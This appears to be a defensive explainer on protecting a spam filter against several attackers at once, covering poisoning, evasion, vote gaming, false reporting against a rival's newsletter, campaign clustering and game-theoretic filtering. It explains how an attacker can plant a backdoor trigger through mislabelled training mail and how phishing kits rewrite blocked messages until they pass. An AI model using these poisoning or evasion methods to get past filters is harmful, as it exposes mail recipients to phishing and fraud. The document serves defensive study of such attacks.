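# Defending one classifier against several attackers at once, with spam filtering as the main example

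## How a spam filter decides, learns and is attacked

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming mail into spam, which the recipient probably doesn't want, and ham, which the recipient probably does. Most filters today are classifiers, which use a learning algorithm to work out from labelled examples which features of a message go with which label. New examples arrive every day, and recipients supply many of the labels by pressing "report spam" or "not spam". An attacker can therefore mislead the filter by changing what they send or by changing what the filter learns.

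Many people attack a spam filter at the same time, and not all of them have the same goal. Theory has been slow to account for this. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) modelled the problem as a game between one attacker and one defender. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the existing surveys and found none that systematically described how attackers might work together.

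### From message to score

SpamBayes, an open-source filter from 2002, is a convenient specimen because its arithmetic is short and public. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set it out in 2008. The filter cuts the header and body of a message into tokens, which are roughly words. For each token w it takes the share of past spam that contains w (call it p) and the share of past ham that contains w (call it q), and computes

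P(w) = p / (p + q).

If the word "tender" occurs in 1 of 1,000 spam messages and 9 of 1,000 ham messages, it gets 0.001 / 0.010 = 0.1. Rare words would give wild values, since a single sighting in spam yields P = 1. The filter therefore pulls each value towards a prior guess x:

f(w) = (s·x + N·P(w)) / (s + N),

where N is the number of training messages that contain w and s sets how hard the prior pulls. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the single sighting counts as 0.75, and "tender" moves from 0.1 to about 0.14.

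The filter then combines the most informative tokens by Fisher's method, which tests whether many small pieces of evidence point the same way more than chance would explain. The test produces a number A, which is near 1 if the tokens jointly look like spam, and a number B, which is near 1 if they jointly look like ham. The message's score is (1 + A − B) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes treats a score up to 0.15 as ham and a score above 0.9 as spam, and marks everything in between "unsure".

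Commercial filters use much more than the words in a message. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists signals such as the sender's IP address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and what users do with the mail. The last step is still much the same, in that the filter compares a score with a threshold. Microsoft 365 gives each message a spam confidence level, where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam, and by default both go to the junk folder. Mail from bulk senders also gets a complaint level. If that level reaches a threshold, which the administrator can adjust, the message by default gets a spam confidence level of 6.

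### Two errors and what they cost

Ham treated as spam is a false positive, and spam treated as ham is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a small firm receives 1,000 messages in a week, 600 of them ham and 400 spam. The counts here are invented. Each of the last three columns adds up the harm from both kinds of error, using a different assumption about how many delivered spam messages are as bad as one blocked ham message.

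| Block above | Ham blocked | Spam delivered | Cost if blocked ham counts 1 | Cost if it counts 9 | Cost if it counts 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 58 | 598 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 25 | 115 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each view picks a different threshold. There is a general rule behind this. If the score were an accurate probability p that the message is spam, and blocking ham cost k times as much as delivering spam, then blocking would pay whenever p > k(1 − p), which is to say p > k / (k + 1). For k = 1, 9 and 99 that gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. (The SpamBayes score is not quite a probability, so its default of 0.9 does not amount to a claim that k is nine.)

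The main reason to set k above one is that people notice spam in their inbox but not legitimate mail that has been blocked. A recipient deletes a stray advertisement in seconds, but as Nelson and colleagues point out, the typical user rarely if ever looks in the spam folder, so an order or an invoice that lands there may be lost. *Adversarial classification* (2018) also treats blocking a ham message as typically the worse outcome. In the *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), by the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, a product's final score was its spam catch rate minus five times its weighted false positive rate. The current test, described in *VBSpam for end-users*, still gives false positives the larger weight. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), Coro Email Security caught 99.758% of spam with 0.38% false positives. Under the 2016 rule, and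 leaving newsletters aside, those false positives would take about 1.9 points off its score, roughly eight times as much as the spam it missed.

The asymmetry is a rule of thumb and can reverse. One convincing phishing message (one that tricks the reader into giving up a password or a payment) may do more harm than a hundred lost newsletters. Microsoft in effect uses a different k for phishing. It always quarantines high-confidence phishing messages, and recipients cannot release them on their own.

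Average error rates are now very low. Bitdefender GravityZone Premium had some of the best results in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), catching 99.982% of spam and blocking no ham. Such figures are good evidence that a filter handles most mail correctly, but much weaker evidence that it stops any particular attacker. If a phisher sends 10 of the 100,000 spam messages in a test and all 10 get through, the catch rate falls by 0.01 percentage points.

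### Learning from mail that attackers also send

Spam changes, so the operator has to retrain the filter. Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains weekly on the mail everyone has received. An attacker's messages are hard to keep out of the training set. They are included if the operator trains on all mail, and also if somebody labels a training set by hand, though they are then correctly labelled as spam. Training only on the filter's mistakes does not reliably keep them out either, because an attacker may be able to design messages that the current filter misclassifies.

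Large providers get some of their labels from users. Van Allen (2015), reporting Google's claim that Gmail misfiled less than 0.05% of wanted mail, attributed much of the success to users clicking "Report spam". These reports still matter. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Submitting a report takes little effort, and anyone who controls many accounts can submit many reports.

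### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means changing a message so that an already trained filter lets it through. For example, a pill seller might misspell the product's name and pad the advertisement with words from ordinary office mail. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls these techniques bad word obfuscation and good word insertion. More recent variants use look-alike letters and invisible characters, both of which spammers try on Gmail, according to 9to5Google. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that adding a fairly small number of words could get about half of currently blocked spam past a filter.

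Poisoning means corrupting the examples or labels from which the filter learns. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from seeing competing bids. The contractor sends the client obvious spam containing words likely to occur in those bids, and the filter learns to associate the words with spam. Adding 20 such messages to the training set as spam raises the score of "tender" from 0.14 to 0.69 under the same formula. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the scores of rare words like this one are the easiest to change, because they are based on few earlier messages.

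In the 2008 experiments by Nelson and colleagues, a well-informed attack of this type kept the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time. A cruder attack, which put whole dictionaries into spam so that nearly every word became suspect, made SpamBayes useless with 101 messages, about 1% of the training set. That percentage somewhat understates the attack's size. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail held six to seven times as many tokens as all the original mail together, which a watchful operator ought to notice. The vulnerability to small shares of bad training data extends beyond SpamBayes. Barreno and colleagues describe a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that, in a standard model of learning, an attacker who controls at least ε / (1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent the learner from getting its error rate down to ε. For an error rate of 1%, that share is just under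 1%.

A backdoor is an association, planted through poisoned training data, that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred harmless messages to the training set, all labelled as ham and with the same odd phrase in the footer. Months later, the filter passes a phishing message with that footer. It still handles all other mail normally, so researchers use two measures of the damage. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants. An effective backdoor keeps clean accuracy high and raises the attack success rate. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,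 note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also caution that most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, without proof that they must.

### Four attackers

An imaginary mail provider with four attackers, all of whom have real counterparts, will serve as the running example.

The bulk seller sends campaigns, which are sets of messages from one attacker for one purpose, and disguises the words in them. This attacker cares about how many messages get through rather than about any single one, so a filter that stops half of a campaign only doubles the number of messages the seller must send to reach each customer. The seller can disguise the words only so much, because a garbled advertisement sells less.

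The phisher needs only one message to reach one accountant, and sends it from hijacked accounts. The address, domain and authentication are then all genuine, so the sender signals that help catch the bulk seller make the phisher's message look legitimate. Microsoft warns that mail from a list of allowed senders skips most checks other than those for malware and high-confidence phishing, so the message is even more likely to get through if the recipient's administrator has put the hijacked sender on such a list.

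A third attacker is an organised group that controls many accounts, sends its own spam to them and reports it as "not spam". This is called vote gaming, and it poisons the training data through the labels. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, attack mail always entered training as spam, a restriction that vote gaming removes. They expected attack mail labelled as ham to be more powerful, because it could get spam into the inbox.

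The competitor wants a false positive, in which the filter blocks a rival shop's newsletter. To cause one, it signs up for the newsletter under many names and reports every issue as spam. This use of reports to get legitimate mail penalised is called feedback weaponisation. Standard tests may understate the harm. Virus Bulletin's 2016 formula gave a blocked newsletter a fifth of the weight of other blocked legitimate mail, and capped the number of blocked newsletters counted at a fifth of all newsletters in the test. That is sensible for the average reader, who can live without a newsletter, but the newsletter may bring in most of the shop's trade.

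### Why defeating each attacker separately is not enough

Attackers are independent if they ignore one another, opposed if their goals conflict, and colluding if they plan together. The bulk seller and the phisher are probably independent. The voting group and the competitor become opposed if the group's spam and the shop's newsletter advertise the same goods, because the group wants the filter to treat the shared vocabulary as ham and the competitor wants it treated as spam. Duddu and colleagues count attackers as colluding only if they explicitly coordinate, carrying out one attack and using its outcome to improve another. They cite cyber-crime markets, where one criminal sells stolen data for another to exploit, as evidence that people with different aims cooperate this way.

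Suppose the operator has shown that the filter withstands each of the four attackers separately. Let L(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) be the filter's loss when the seller takes action a₁, the phisher a₂, the voting group a₃ and the competitor a₄, where 0 means that an attacker stays away. The operator has put limits on L(a₁, 0, 0, 0), L(0, a₂, 0, 0) and so on. Without further assumptions, these limits do not constrain L(a₁, 0, 0, a₄), the loss when the seller and the competitor both attack, and it can exceed the sum of their separate losses.

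This can happen even when the attackers don't know of one another. Suppose the filter blocks messages that score above 0.90, and the shop's newsletter scores 0.60. If the competitor's false reports raise the newsletter's score to 0.80, it still arrives. In a separate attack, the seller disguises an advertisement, which lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.82. The operator responds by lowering the threshold to 0.78, which blocks the advertisement and still lets the newsletter through at 0.60. The filter handles each attack correctly when it happens alone. But if the two coincide, the newsletter scores 0.80, and the filter blocks it because the operator lowered the threshold to 0.78 to stop the seller.

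Attackers who collude can carry out attacks that none of them could manage alone. Using a backdoor requires influence over training and control of a later message. The voting group can influence training and the phisher controls the message, so the group can plant a trigger and sell it to the phisher. Testing each attacker separately would miss this attack, because the group never sends a phishing message and the phisher never touches the training data. Duddu and colleagues found the general pattern in earlier work: poisoning can make evasion easier. They explain this by the unusual examples that poisoning adds to the training data, since models are already weak on such examples. Even when colluding attackers all use the same kind of attack, a limit on how many messages or accounts each one controls (the attack budget) does not limit how many they control together.

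Making a filter stricter overall has drawbacks. Barreno and colleagues argue that changes which make a learner more robust in the worst case will generally make it less effective on average, and Duddu and colleagues cite work in which a defence against one risk increases another. The operator therefore has to choose what to defend against, which raises several questions. Who is attacking, and what does each attacker want? Which filtering policy works best when the mix of attackers is uncertain? Can one filter learn to detect several kinds of disguise? Do attackers who poison the same data help or hinder one another, and how can the operator remove their examples or outvote them? How useful are spam reports when organised groups submit them too? How should the operator test a new filter before release, and what should they monitor afterwards? Which defences still work when several attackers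 are active at once?

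## Finding out who is attacking and what each wants

Operators seldom learn who is behind an attack. In November 2025, Google sued 25 people over the phishing service Lighthouse but could not name any of them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Its June 2026 suit over another service, Outsider, is titled *Google v. Does 1-25* (Brittain, *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit*).

The operator of a spam filter needs to know which messages come from the same attacker, what that attacker wants, and how the attacker would react if the filter changed, but does not need the attacker's name. The operator can group messages into campaigns, infer each campaign's goal from the action requested of the reader, and then record what the attacker can change, how much money or effort each change takes, and whether the attacker can test the filter or influence its training.

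### Grouping messages into campaigns

Wording is the obvious clue that two messages belong together. Links, sending hosts and timing also help, because an attacker who changes one of these often leaves the others alone. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EPhishCADE*, combined several clues to group the links in phishing mail. Their program looks up the network addresses behind each link, downloads the page and reads the text in a screenshot of it. It starts by grouping pages with similar layouts. It then connects any two links that share a network address, and gives the connection a weight:

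w(u, v) = the number of clues on which links u and v agree.

The clues include the words in the link, the text of the page, the brand it imitates and the date somebody first reported it. Sharing many addresses counts as two clues. An algorithm splits the resulting network into clusters whose members are heavily connected to each other. Since one attacker may use unrelated hosts, the program finally merges clusters whose pages have similar text.

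If two of the bulk seller's links share an address, a brand and a launch date, their connection has weight 3. A stranger's link on the same rented server shares only the address and gets weight 1, so the algorithm will probably cut it off.

Kang and colleagues tried this on 3,812 phishing links from August 2023. Grouping by layout alone gave 1,050 groups, 615 of them with a single link. The extra clues reduced the total to 891, which would give an analyst 15% fewer cases to open. But nobody knew which links truly belonged to the same campaign, so it's unclear how many of the merges were right. In one example, the program linked six groups of bank-themed pages, partly because one group shared a network address with three others. Those groups could share an address because the same attacker ran them or because they used the same hosting company.

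A large provider can't compare every pair of messages, since a million messages make about 500 billion pairs. *Web Phishing Net (WPN)* (2025) avoids the comparisons by hashing. The method turns each link into a point in space, cuts the space with k planes, and puts links in the same group if they fall on the same side of every plane. With random planes, two points at an angle of θ degrees end up together with probability

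(1 − θ/180)^k.

Near-copies at 18 degrees have an 81% chance of falling on the same side of every plane when there are two planes, but only 35% when there are ten. For unrelated links at 90 degrees, the chance is 25% with two planes and 0.1% with ten. More planes therefore mean fewer wrong merges but more wrong splits. Repeating the process with new planes greatly reduces the wrong splits. In five rounds of ten planes, near-copies land in the same group at least once 88% of the time, and unrelated links 0.5% of the time.

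Some human checking is still worthwhile. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which analysed scam texts, two researchers read 50 messages from each computed group and merged groups that overlapped. However, they were sorting messages by type of scam rather than by attacker, so two gangs that used the same script would correctly be placed in the same group.

### A campaign that changed its disguise

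Microsoft (2026) describes one large campaign in enough detail to show how the clues combine. On 8 February 2026, a signature (a fixed pattern that a filter searches for) designed to find a rare kind of invisible character matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. An attacker was putting the characters inside words such as "funding", which looked normal to the reader but no longer matched a keyword. These figures count matches, not deliveries. Other layers of Microsoft's filter, which didn't rely on detecting the characters, flagged over 99% of the messages.

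About 96% of the matches came from domains whose names were made from a small set of financial words. The names of the 20 busiest domains on 9 February used only 28 different words in total. About 92% of the mail came from one block of network addresses, and volume fell to almost nothing every weekend. All of this is hard to explain without a single campaign, even though the messages came from hundreds of domains.

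The network block alone would have been a poor clue, because it belongs to ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing company, and also carries honest customers' newsletters. An operator who blocked it outright would have blocked those newsletters too, which is what the competitor wants. The return addresses were more specific, because the same few customer account numbers recurred across the many domains.

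Use of the invisible characters dropped sharply after 15 May. The campaign had begun months before the attacker adopted them, and it continued after the drop. Anyone who identified the campaign only by these characters would have concluded that it began in February and ended in May. It is safer to define a campaign by several clues and to expect some of them to disappear.

### Why many attackers can look like one

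A phishing kit is a package of fake pages, message templates and sending tools that one criminal sells or rents to others. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* attributes 2.5 million text messages to one such kit, Outsider, all sent to Android users in two weeks of May 2026. The kit rents for $88 a week or more, according to Swift (2026) in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*. Some members of the group behind it maintain over 290 templates, while others supply lists of targets, sending equipment or money laundering, according to eWeek's *Google Lawsuit*. One allegation involving AI, reported in Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), is that members encouraged one another to write the websites' code with Google's Gemini chatbot.

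Customers of such a service may never have met, yet they send similar messages with links to similar pages on the same hosts. Even their timing can coincide. In early March 2026 Microsoft and its partners disrupted the servers of Tycoon2FA, another shared kit. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) records a 74% fall in mail linked to the kit in May, to 1.5 million messages. On a chart, that could pass for one attacker giving up. (The takedown can't account for the whole decline, since Microsoft had counted about 23 million such messages in November and only around 9 million in January.)

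Kits that test the filter can also make separate attackers look as if they are colluding. In November, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) described one such kit, TheMailer, which sends trial messages and rewrites those that a spam filter blocks until they reach the inbox. It also adapts campaigns to the recipient's mail provider, according to IlSoftware.it's *Allarme TheMailer*. If a provider starts blocking a phrase on Monday, every customer of such a kit might drop it by Wednesday. The customers would seem to have coordinated, even though each had only tested messages against the same filter. This is not collusion under the definition that Duddu and colleagues use. The distinction would be less clear if a kit pooled its customers' test results, because each customer would then learn from the others' failures. TheMailer's customers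 run it on their own machines, which makes pooling less likely.

The more common a feature is among unrelated attackers, the less it shows that two messages sharing it came from the same one. Suppose one message has a feature that a fraction f of unrelated attackers also use. A second message has it with probability f if it comes from someone else, and at most 1 if it comes from the same attacker, so finding the feature in both multiplies the odds of a common attacker by at most 1/f. A kit behind a quarter of all phishing raises the odds at most fourfold, while a customer number that one in 10,000 unrelated senders would share can raise them 10,000-fold. Simply counting clues would give the two equal weight. If page text, layout and host all come with the kit, they are only one clue, and the operator shouldn't multiply their factors together. Kang and colleagues noticed a version of this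 problem in their own data, where the location of the network address matched on every connection in their five most cohesive campaigns. They concluded that a clue common to all campaigns could be dropped.

### Why one attacker can look like many

Machine-written variation causes the opposite mistake. The security firm Huntress examined hundreds of phishing incidents in early 2026 and found no two lures identical, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). Outsider had over a million links for about 9,000 fake sites, more than 110 per site. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports data from another firm, Cofense, showing that 76% of the initial links in 2025 attacks appeared only once, but 94% of those used infrastructure Cofense had seen before.

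The best controlled evidence on this comes from Telegram, a messaging service, rather than from mail. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, took real posts from up to 195 channels and added campaigns by 5 to 20 invented channels, with text from a language model. They therefore knew exactly which channels belonged together. For channels i and j they counted matching posts c and total posts n, and computed

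w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(n(i) · n(j)).

The division matters because busy news channels have many similar posts even when they aren't coordinating. A channel's suspicion score was the sum of its five largest values of w. The table gives the chance that a random campaign channel scored higher than a random innocent one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Clue | Attacker leaves it exposed | Attacker makes a simple change |
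|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 (rewording) |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 (spreading posts over six hours) |
| Shared link | 1.00 | no information (leaving out the link) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 (one post a day instead of four, on vaguer themes) |

Similarity of meaning had by far the best scores, 0.87–0.94, and even matched posts in English with posts in Russian. These scores overstate its practical value because innocent channels far outnumber campaign channels. For these quiet campaigns, an analyst who opened the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign member. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the method also had to flag 16.6% of the innocent ones. For busier campaigns that share was 0.3% or less. Channels that relay the same news agencies were especially likely to be wrongly flagged.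 In email, shops that paste the same supplier's product descriptions into their newsletters might have this problem.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced the real channels with simulated ones that used the same language model as the campaign. The figure for similar meaning fell to about 0.6, mainly because the simulated innocent channels resembled one another about 40 times as strongly as the real ones did. If honest businesses increasingly write their newsletters with a few popular models, wording may become a weaker clue in mail too. The experiment had no equivalent of sending hosts, which the Cofense figures suggest are harder to vary than text.

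### What the campaign asks of the reader

Once the operator has a group, the group's goal is often clear from what the reader is meant to do, such as buy pills, log in or pay an invoice. Links alone won't always reveal the goal. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* (2026) describes a kit whose messages contain only a phone number, and the theft happens during the call.

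Language models have made it practical to label attackers' goals in bulk. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes a mail filter that tags unwanted messages with categories such as prize notifications and sales outreach. It found a persistent pattern of phishing that imitates an ordinary business offer. A labeller that used only the wording would group such a message with bulk sellers' advertisements, so the operator should also check what the linked page requests. To measure how often a labeller makes this mistake, the operator could use the 23,100 generated emails in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025), though live mail may be harder to label. Each email is marked as phishing, spam or valid, with a note of the attacker's intent.

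Two of the four attackers in the running example are hard to find this way. The voting group is distinctive in how it votes, but its messages look like any other spam. The competitor sends no messages, so the operator can find it only by grouping the accounts that report the newsletter.

### What each attacker can afford

Costs help to predict what an attacker will do next. Let d be the share of messages that arrive, r the share of arrivals that lead to a payment, v the attacker's gain from each payment and c the cost of sending one message. Leaving fixed costs aside, sending pays if

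d · r · v > c, or equivalently d > c / (r · v).

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A bulk seller pays $100 to send a million messages, makes one sale per 50,000 that arrive, and earns $25 on each sale, so the seller breaks even when 20% of the messages arrive. A phisher spends $5 on each carefully prepared message and gets $20,000 from one in 50 that arrive, so the phisher breaks even at 1.25%. If a filter blocked 90% of both campaigns, the seller would lose money and the phisher would still make a large profit.

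Bulk spam has never been very lucrative. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Those figures are old, but even small cost increases matter to a business with so little revenue. They also warned that proposals to solve spam may fail because they ignore spammers' ability to adapt.

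By the same formula, a disguise raises profit only if it increases delivery by a larger factor than it reduces sales. If misspelling doubles the share of advertisements that arrive but halves the share of readers who buy, the seller gains nothing. Invisible characters and fluent machine rewriting are more worrying because they needn't put readers off. However, invisible characters are so rare in ordinary mail that they make spam easier to detect.

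*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found, in an experiment with 7,700 participants, that automatically personalised messages had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing and that personalising them cost very little. If payments rose in proportion to clicks, which the experiment did not test, the phisher in the example would need about 0.4% of messages to arrive to break even.

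Kits are now cheap enough that most determined attackers can buy capabilities they lack. Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025) describes a kit with automatic rewording and spam checks that sold for a one-time payment of $1,000. TheMailer costs up to $6,000, which the seller in the example could recover with 240 sales and the phisher with one success. ATHR costs $4,000 plus 10% of profits, a share that does not deter attackers because they keep the other 90%. Kits are also becoming more complete. According to Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026), criminals used to buy fake pages, domain tools and text-message gateways from separate sellers, but Bluekit combines many of these functions in one package. The operator should therefore record what an attacker could afford to rent as well as what the attacker has already done.

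For the four attackers, the record might look like this:

| Attacker | Wants | Can change | Cost of a change | Can test the filter? | Can influence training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk seller | Purchases from many readers | Wording, links, domains, hosts | New domains; lost sales if the text is harder to read | Yes, by mailing its own accounts | A little, through the mail it sends |
| Phisher | A password or payment from one accountant | Wording, pretext, hijacked account | Another hijacked account; a failed attempt may alert the target | Partly, since its test accounts lack the target's settings | Hardly, with so few messages |
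| Voting group | Its own spam in the inbox | Votes, accounts, wording | Replacing accounts that the provider closes | Yes, in the accounts it controls | Yes, through labels |
| Competitor | A rival's newsletter blocked | Reports and subscriptions, but not the newsletter | Replacing accounts that the provider closes | Yes, by watching where the newsletter lands | Yes, through labels |

Each entry is an estimate and needs a date. The testing column probably goes out of date fastest, because an attacker can acquire automatic testing in an afternoon.

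### When the groups are wrong

Suppose the seller and the phisher rent the same kit, and the operator merges their mail into one campaign of 10,000 advertisements and ten phishing messages. Because most of the messages are advertisements, the operator treats them all as bulk advertising and sends them to the junk folder instead of quarantine. The accountant may then find a phishing message in the junk folder and open it. The operator may also expect the whole campaign to stop once 90% of it fails to arrive, but only the advertisements would stop. If the group also includes honest senders who use the same marketing platform, every action against it creates false positives.

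Merging several attackers into one also exaggerates how much any one of them can do. Five independent attackers with 100 accounts each look like a single organisation with 500. An operator who prepares for that organisation may choose a stricter filter than the real threat justifies and so block more ham.

Wrongly splitting one attacker's activity into several groups hides the size of the attack. If rewriting splits the seller's 10,000 messages into 200 groups of 50, a rule that alerts an analyst to any group above 100 will not flag any of them. Limits on influence fail in the same way. If the operator caps the weight of each group of voters, a voting group that looks like 50 separate groups gets 50 times the weight the operator intended.

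In doubtful cases it helps to label the kit and the campaign separately, so that a shared tool isn't automatically treated as evidence of a shared attacker. Often the operator doesn't need to settle who sent a message, because one that asks for a password belongs in quarantine whichever gang sent it. Identifying the attacker matters more when the operator uses the groups to estimate how common each type of attacker is. With the seller split into 200 groups and the phisher in one, a simple count would suggest that 99.5% of attackers are bulk sellers, and a filter tuned to that mix would almost ignore the phisher.

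## Choosing a filtering policy against an unknown mix of attackers

After learning roughly which types of attacker exist and what each can change, the operator must choose one filtering policy for all of them, without knowing which type sent the next message. The attackers have the advantage of moving second, because they can send test messages to the running filter. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and followers respond after seeing it. The operator is the leader and should choose the policy that will work best after the attackers have responded, which may not be the one that works best on last month's mail.

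### One attacker who reacts

*Adversarial classification* (2004) analyzed a single attacker facing a naive Bayes filter, which adds up evidence from individual words. Each word's weight is the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in ham, and the filter blocks a message if its total weight is above a threshold. The attacker looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the simplest experiment, a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word cost one, so the attacker could add up to 20 words.

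For each message that looks like ham, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the attacker would have turned into it. If the total is high enough compared with the probability that an honest sender wrote the message, the filter blocks it.

The test mail contained 2,412 ham messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no ham, while the ordinary one had blocked two ham messages. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new words, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164.

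These recoveries are impressive, but the filter was given the attacker's exact costs, and the attacker knew the filter's weights and assumed it would not adapt. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a filter. The main experiments behind these recoveries also stopped after one move by each side. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. The attacker padded spam with the words most typical of ham, the filter learned to discount those words, the attacker dropped them, and they soon looked typical of ham again. An operator who always retrains against the latest disguise could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

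Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, instead looked for a filter that would still be a good choice after the senders had reacted to it. Write a message as a list of numbers x, one for each feature, and the filter as a list of weights w, so that a high score w·x means spam. Senders can change each message xᵢ into x′ᵢ. The operator's problem, slightly simplified, is to

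choose w to minimise Σ cᵢ · loss(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²,

where the changed messages x′₁, …, x′ₙ are those that minimise Σ dᵢ · s(w·x′ᵢ) + (σ/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Here yᵢ is the true label, and cᵢ and dᵢ are the importance of message i to the operator and to its sender. The operator's loss is large when the filter is wrong, and ρ penalises needlessly complicated filters. The sender's loss s rises with the score, because the filter blocks high scores, and σ sets the penalty for changing a message. If several reactions are equally good for the senders, the operator plans for the one that is worst for the operator. The senders' changes depend on w, so the operator's optimisation problem contains the senders' problem. Such nested problems are NP-hard even when all the formulas are linear, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

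One version has a simple solution. If s is just the score and all messages matter equally to their senders (dᵢ = 1/n), the best reaction is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − w/σ,

which lowers every score by ‖w‖²/σ. With σ = 10 and two features weighted 2 and 1, the senders can lower their scores by (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. With weights of 1.5 and 1.5, they can lower them by only 0.45. Other things being equal, a filter that spreads its weight over many features is harder to get around than one that relies on a few.

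Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections, some of which covered several years. Their most successful Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The corresponding counts were 48 and 9 against a filter that assumed senders only wanted to do as much damage as possible, and 16 and 14 against one that assumed both sides moved at the same time. So it helped a lot to expect a self-interested reaction, but the order of moves made little difference. The advantage shrank with more training data and was slight on a collection that covered only a few months. The test also didn't measure how senders would react to these filters, because the later mail came from senders who had been reacting to other ones.

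The model also merges all senders, honest and dishonest, into a single player, and this limitation matters more here. A filter that is optimal against this combined sender may not work well against either the bulk seller or the phisher.

### One filter, several types of attacker

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows how likely each type of opponent is, but not which type it will face. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) describes a method based on this idea, the nested Stackelberg game. Two of the three researchers introduced it in 2016.

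The operator first solves a separate game against each type of attacker, using Brückner and Scheffer's approach. This gives one filter for each type, such as one that expects light editing and another that expects heavy editing. The operator then works out how well each filter would do against every type. Finally, the operator treats the filters as the options in a larger game and calculates how often to use each. Choosing among filters at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Attackers may know the probabilities, but not which filter will handle a particular message.

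Let qᵢ be the probability of using filter i, πₜ the share of attacks that come from type t, and Dₜ(i, j) the share of type t's messages that filter i delivers when they use disguise j. The last step is to

choose q to minimise Σₜ πₜ · Σᵢ qᵢ · Dₜ(i, jₜ),

where jₜ is the disguise that type t prefers once it knows q.

An invented example shows why this can help. Filter W mostly examines words and filter L mostly examines links. Type A makes 60% of the attacks and type B the other 40%. Either type can disguise its words or hide its links, with these delivery rates:

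| Type and disguise | Against filter W | Against filter L |
|---|---|---|
| A disguises words | 80% | 20% |
| A hides links | 10% | 70% |
| B disguises words | 90% | 30% |
| B hides links | 30% | 60% |

If the operator uses W with probability p and L otherwise, each attacker chooses the tactic with the higher delivery rate. For A, the rates are 0.2 + 0.6p for disguised words and 0.7 − 0.6p for hidden links. For B, they are 0.3 + 0.6p and 0.6 − 0.3p.

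| p | A delivers | B delivers | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only L) | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5/12 | 45% | 55% | 49% |
| 1 (only W) | 80% | 90% | 84% |

The best single filter is L, which lets through 66%. The best mixture uses W five times in twelve and L the rest of the time, and lets through 49%. The mixture does better because attackers must choose a disguise before they know which filter they will meet.

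As p rises from zero, both types at first deliver less, because both are hiding links and W is good at catching that. At p = 1/3, B switches to disguising words, and raising p further helps B. A makes the same switch at p = 5/12. Between those two values, raising p reduces what A delivers by as much as it increases what B delivers, so the best p depends on which group is larger. If B came to make more than half of the attacks, the best p would move to 1/3.

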